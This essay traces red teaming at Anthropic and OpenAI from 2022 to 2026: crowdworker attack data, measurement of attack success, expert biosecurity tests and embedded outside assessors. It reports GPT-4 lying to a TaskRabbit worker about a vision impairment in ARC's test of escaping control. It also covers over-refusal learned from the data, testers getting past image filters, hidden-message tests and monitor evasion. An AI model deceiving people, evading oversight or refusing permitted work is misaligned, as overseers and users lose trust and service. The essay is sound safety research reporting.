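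The figure for the five-point scale is low partly because the measure treats a 3 and a 4 as being as far apart as a 0 and a 4, but the yes-or-no figure is also modest. Choosing between two replies was no easier. Bai and colleagues compared workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 pairs, which included ordinary requests for help. The two groups agreed only 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

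Ganguli and colleagues also list the data set's limitations. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and neither they nor the researchers could be sure the answers would work. Nobody tried to get harmful code, although the models were trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also found kinds of attack that worked but don't appear in the data, including one that has the model play a malevolent character.

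### Evasive replies and what the data taught

Rejection sampling protected the model largely by making it evasive. Bai and colleagues think a model can probably score very well on a red teamer's prompt by replying "I can't answer that", which it can learn to do just by recognizing harmful requests. At an earlier stage, many of their RLHF models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The red teaming sessions made the evasiveness worse because the conversation always continued from the more harmful reply. Beyond the first turn, a model could therefore learn little from the data about how to answer a harmful request well.

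An outside audit by Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), later found few good answers in the released data. They read about 4,200 of the conversations that the data marks as the less harmful of two. The assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the harm in only 11.8% of them. In 44.5% it was harmless because it failed to give a useful answer, for instance by repeating the question, and in 43.7% it was still harmful, though less so than the alternative. Only one person labeled each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but acceptable replies would remain a minority even if many labels were wrong.

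The auditors also trained small, older models on the data. One of them, GPT-2 Large, learned to refuse 61% of unsafe prompts, but also refused 34% of safe ones. When trained only on Anthropic's helpfulness data, it refused almost nothing. In another test, using safe prompts about different groups, it refused 92% of those containing the term "African American" and 20% of those containing "older". The auditors link this to the most frequent terms in the red teaming data, where "Muslim" and "Jewish", for example, are more common than in the helpfulness data.

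Anthropic had already tried to fix the evasiveness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) concede that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. They kept the red teamers' prompts but replaced the human judgments of harm with a model's. A model answered each prompt, criticized its answer according to a short list of written principles, and rewrote it. A model also chose between pairs of replies to train a new preference model. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant, which explained its objections instead of evading the question. However, Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to favor the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and it had not given the first group that instruction.

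### From crowdworkers to specialists

Ganguli and colleagues had suggested asking specialist organizations to test what crowdworkers could not judge. Anthropic describes its first such project in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tested whether a model could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. The experts used a secure version of the model without the monitoring that covers public users. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also taught them how to get around the model's refusals.

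The experts first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though rarely in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic judged that the added danger was probably small but growing, and could become real within two to three years. It also reported that changes to training and new classifiers reduced harmful answers.

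Later tests were consistent with that forecast. In March 2025, Anthropic reported a small experiment in which its latest model gave novices some help with planning tasks related to weapons, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The experts who tested the model disagreed about how much it had improved. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious user. The company therefore launched it with a block that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026, it narrowed the block, which cut the number of diverted questions by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic made these assessments of its own models, but the block had a commercial cost, so the company is unlikely to have exaggerated the danger to attract customers.

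### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers now study the disagreement among Anthropic's raters. A large sample evens out random mistakes, but it doesn't help if raters make different mistakes on different models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two models truly succeed half the time and a judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. With one model, the judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. With the other, the judge catches 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it.

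Success rates also depend on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison of two methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, because the first had 392 tries per request and the second had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. For the same reason, the 35% success rate of Anthropic's workers can't be compared with the 3.7% from DeepMind's simplest method. The workers saw two replies per turn and could change tactics, while DeepMind's red model asked one question and got one answer.

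In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming to examine how researchers make this judgment. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever their classifier or judging model counted as harmful.

They then applied eight common evaluators to the same 2,080 replies from two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model had been given 520 harmful requests under each of two kinds of attack. One evaluator searched for phrases typical of refusals, three were classifiers, and four used prompts to have GPT-4o judge the reply. For the weaker attack, Wan also labeled all 1,040 replies by hand and counted 48 successful attacks.

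By the hand labels, the weaker attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Llama 3 looked safer than Llama 2 under the HarmBench classifier (1.9% against 4.4%) but more dangerous under OpenAI's moderation classifier (7.7% against 3.5%). HarmBench had missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, while OpenAI's classifier, which scored only the reply, had flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if every score of 3 or more counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

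All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successful attacks. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to two ways of judging success, by whether the model did what the user asked or by whether the result could hurt anyone. For example, a model can comply with a request for fake news by writing a story too absurd to hurt anyone.

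The study's limits include a single human judge, one set of requests and two fairly old models. It also shows that large differences can be visible even with a poor measure. The stronger attack alters the model's internals so that it rarely refuses. Its success rate was far higher than the weaker attack's under every evaluator, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. The researchers recommend that red teaming studies state what they count as harm, check the evaluator against some human labels, and try a second evaluator before ranking models.

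### Publishing the attacks

Anthropic released its transcripts in August 2022, with the workers' ratings and the preference model's scores but not the model. Ganguli and colleagues argued that other researchers could use the data to build classifiers, develop automated red teaming and learn what successful attacks look like. Few could afford to collect such data themselves, since the workers alone had cost at least $60,000 and the full cost was at least ten times that.

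Ganguli and colleagues also described the risks of releasing the data. Someone could use it to train a deliberately harmful model, and that June an independent researcher had trained one on posts from an extremist message board. The transcripts might expose weaknesses in products already in use, upset readers, or contain personal information that Anthropic's filter had missed. Journalists or critics might pick out the worst examples to embarrass the company. After consulting academics and people at three other companies, Ganguli and colleagues decided that the benefits were greater, but they would have preferred a neutral forum for making such decisions.

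They saw that risk of embarrassment as one reason most organizations that red team their models have strong incentives to keep the results to themselves. They expected the problem to get worse as models became more capable and red teamers found more serious harms. A year later, Anthropic published only general conclusions from its biosecurity project. It called the details "highly sensitive" and shared them privately with governments and other labs.

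## OpenAI, 2022 to 2026: outside experts for GPT-4 and the Red Teaming Network

OpenAI began external red teaming, or testing by people outside the company, in 2022 with the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that those testers found a way to word requests that got past the defenses against sexual images, and that OpenAI strengthened those defenses before release.

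The GPT-4 exercise was much broader. In August 2022, seven months before the model's release, OpenAI started recruiting specialists in chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, economics, law, education, healthcare and several other fields. It chose fields where earlier models had shown problems or where users were becoming more interested in language models. The GPT-4 system card reports more than 50 experts, while OpenAI's case study for the Frontier Model Forum reports 41, and neither document explains the difference.

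The experts worked in rounds. OpenAI first guessed which areas carried the most risk, had the experts test them, and adjusted its priorities as results came in. It gave them early versions of GPT-4 and then versions with unfinished mitigations. Testing early versions can show a lab what it will have to guard against. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that a model without its later training is harder to use and may not show everything it can do, and that testing it reveals little about how safe the finished product will be.

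*OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), published in the *Financial Times*, draws on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers. Each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour, roughly five times what Anthropic paid its freelancers. If there were 50 testers, they spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total. A million users would exceed 2,000 hours if each used the product for eight seconds. One tester, Heather Frase of CSET, argued that testing had to continue after launch because systems behave differently in real use, and proposed a public register of incidents.

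### What the experts found

Some of the specialists put the same weapons-related questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. According to the system card, they finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and without losing accuracy. However, the model's answers were often too vague to use or simply wrong, and OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone would not be enough to let someone produce a weapon. The comparison is also weak evidence about amateurs, who might act on a bad answer that a specialist can discard at once.

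OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a later exercise that considered novices directly. Specialists tried their own biology scenarios on a model trained to answer any request, then scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. No novices took part, so the scores are experts' estimates. OpenAI calls this work "subject-matter expert probing" and now reserves "red teaming" for stress tests of safeguards, so much of the GPT-4 exercise would not count as red teaming under its current usage.

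Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, tested GPT-4 with outside tools, including a source of scientific papers. White told Murgia that the model suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to have it made. Nobody made the compound, so it's unknown whether the plan would have worked. His result shows that tests of a chatbot alone can miss what the same model can do with tools. This mattered for OpenAI's products because soon after the launch it began letting companies such as Expedia and Instacart connect their services to ChatGPT.

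The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could escape human control. ARC put the model inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this system, running on a cloud computing service with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down. They found GPT-4 ineffective at this. But ARC had only early versions and could not fine-tune them for the task. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. A reliable judgment of the released model would therefore have required testing that version with fine-tuning.

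In one of ARC's tasks, which became famous, GPT-4 had to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

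ARC set the task in this episode, and a researcher carried out GPT-4's commands in the web browser because the model had no good tool for using web pages. People often retell it inaccurately as the story of an AI that hired a human on its own. The episode shows that GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie when one would help finish a task, but ARC's overall result suggests that the model could not have managed the whole operation alone.

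ARC's testing team later became a separate nonprofit, METR, and its access to OpenAI's models improved. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI wrote that the outside assessors of its o3 model, including METR, received both early versions and the final launch candidates. That removes one of the two limits on the 2023 test.

### From findings to training data and repeatable tests

According to Ahmad and colleagues, after a round of red teaming, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers each bad reply and, if so, whether the reply violates it. If no policy applies, they write a new one or change how they want the model to behave.

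OpenAI then turns some findings into training data. After the experts' work on chemistry, for example, it collected more data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests for dangerous substances. At launch, the company reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Since the two models differ in many ways, this figure doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from the experts' work.

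OpenAI turns other findings into tests that it can rerun whenever it changes a model. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its defenses against misleading, sexual and self-harm images, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. In DALL-E 3, a language model passes the user's request to the image generator, so a GPT-4 classifier checked whether that language model refused each bad request or rewrote it into an acceptable one. After the experts testing GPT-4 noticed that it could encode and decode text, OpenAI built tests of whether one model could hide a message that another could read.

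A test built this way is easy to repeat, but it covers only the kinds of problem the experts raised, so the choice of experts matters. OpenAI admitted in the system card that the GPT-4 testers tended to have ties to English-speaking Western countries and either advanced degrees or industry experience. It thought its recruiting had probably favored the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

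The testers' accounts support this. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African tester, told Murgia that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me". Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, tested the model in English and Farsi and found that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Pakzad also found obvious stereotypes about marginalized groups even in later versions, although security testers found that the model became considerably safer in their area over the same months. With only one or two people covering a language or a continent, OpenAI could learn that a problem existed but not how common it was.

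### The Red Teaming Network

In September 2023, OpenAI invited applications for a Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of paid outside experts. Until then it had recruited testers separately before each major release. With the network, it could choose members by expertise and call on them at any stage, including after a model was in use. The announcement listed more than 20 fields, from chemistry and child safety to anthropology and linguistics.

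Applicants needed proven expertise in a relevant field and could not have conflicts of interest, but they did not need experience with AI. OpenAI also looked for people from varied countries and backgrounds who spoke more than one language, which addressed the weakness it had admitted in the GPT-4 exercise. Members might contribute as little as five hours a year, and not everyone would test every model. OpenAI paid them for the projects they joined. Between projects, they could discuss general methods with one another.

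Testers worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some of their work could stay confidential indefinitely, so the Network gave the public no new way to learn what they found. It did let OpenAI choose testers more quickly and from a wider pool. OpenAI still decided who tested what, and it said that findings had appeared in its own system cards and blog posts.

The Network's later history is hard to trace. Applications closed on December 1, 2023. In June 2026, the announcement still gave that date and said OpenAI might reopen applications. Ahmad and colleagues cited the Network in November 2024 as one source of individual experts. A year later, OpenAI's overview of its work with outside testers mentioned "structured red teaming efforts" but did not name the Network. None of these documents gives the number of members.

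OpenAI's external testing grew to more than 100 red teamers for GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. According to the GPT-4o system card, they worked in four phases between March and June 2024. Ten people tested early versions, 30 tested versions with the first mitigations, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases. In the final phase, they talked to the model in real time through the phone app, as customers would.

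The testers found that the model sometimes began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. This could help with fraud and would unpleasantly surprise ordinary users. OpenAI built a defense that detects when the model's voice departs from the approved one, and created tests to check that defense. It also used the testers' range of accents to see whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

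Some of the testing of GPT-4o took place after its release. OpenAI launched the text version in May 2024, while the red teamers were still testing speech, and two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, assessed the model after that launch.

### The objection and OpenAI's white paper

Adding testers doesn't by itself fix the problems that Feffer and colleagues found when they compared red teaming exercises. The purpose of an exercise was often vague, companies disclosed little about it, and its effect on decisions was unclear.

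Much of this criticism applies to the GPT-4 exercise. Its stated purpose was to gain "a more robust understanding" of the model and its risks, which almost any result would satisfy. OpenAI disclosed more than many companies, since the system card shows examples of prompts with the model's replies before and after mitigation. But the card doesn't report how many attempts the experts made or how many succeeded, so readers can't work out a failure rate. OpenAI also didn't state in the card what finding would have delayed the release.

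A white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, published in November 2024, partly answers this objection. They cite it when conceding that red teaming is no cure-all, and they thank Feffer for comments. They recommend starting each area of testing with a specific question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" They then match the design to the goal, using open-ended instructions to search for new risks and a fixed list of threats to check known ones. Testers can run many prompts automatically through direct programming access, or use the ordinary product to see what users will see.

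The paper also lists several limits of external red teaming. A finding may no longer apply once the company updates the model. The method costs too much for many smaller organizations, exposes testers to distressing material, and may reveal attacks that criminals could copy. Testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models improve, testers will need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

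The paper offers less on disclosure. It lists what a company "might choose" to publish, such as which versions it tested and when, which leaves the decision with the company. Ahmad and colleagues concede the most serious part of the objection, about decisions, when they write that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers. Someone other than the lab would set such a threshold in advance, and a result that reached it would oblige the lab to act.

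### Assessors inside the labs

By 2025, OpenAI had published extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. Under one contract, assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval for any publication and keep everything an unreleased model produced confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depended on the results.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed several companies, each as a whole, instead of testing one model before its launch. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. They also approved which private information could appear in the public report.

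In September 2026, after autonomous systems built by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge, and in October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

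OpenAI followed on November 16 with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine the company's controls and whether its monitoring would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the plan.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
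- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives six weeks for this, starting in early December.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The terms differ in what the company can withhold and what the assessor can say about it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms in detail.

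| Arrangement | What the company can hold back | What the assessor can disclose about this |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the redacted material |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable; anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | How redactions affect its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm |
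| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before they become public. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it could also keep an embarrassing finding out of the news around a launch.

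These projects answer the complaint about vague purposes fairly well. Apollo, for instance, will assess four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining controls. Evidence could count against such a claim, but hardly against the aim of understanding GPT-4 better.

Disclosure has improved less than the promises suggested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of support is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.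 Under the 2025 contract terms, OpenAI could have blocked such a report.

Access at OpenAI is narrower, and Transluce says its own is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values these conversations because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The rule against publishing results on internal-only models is probably the more serious restriction for Transluce, since nobody outside the company can test those models instead.

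The effect of red teaming on decisions remains the least certain. Transluce's full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had delayed other models. The campaign notes that few details are public about when and why the committee intervened, so outsiders can't tell whether a red teamer's finding was ever the reason.
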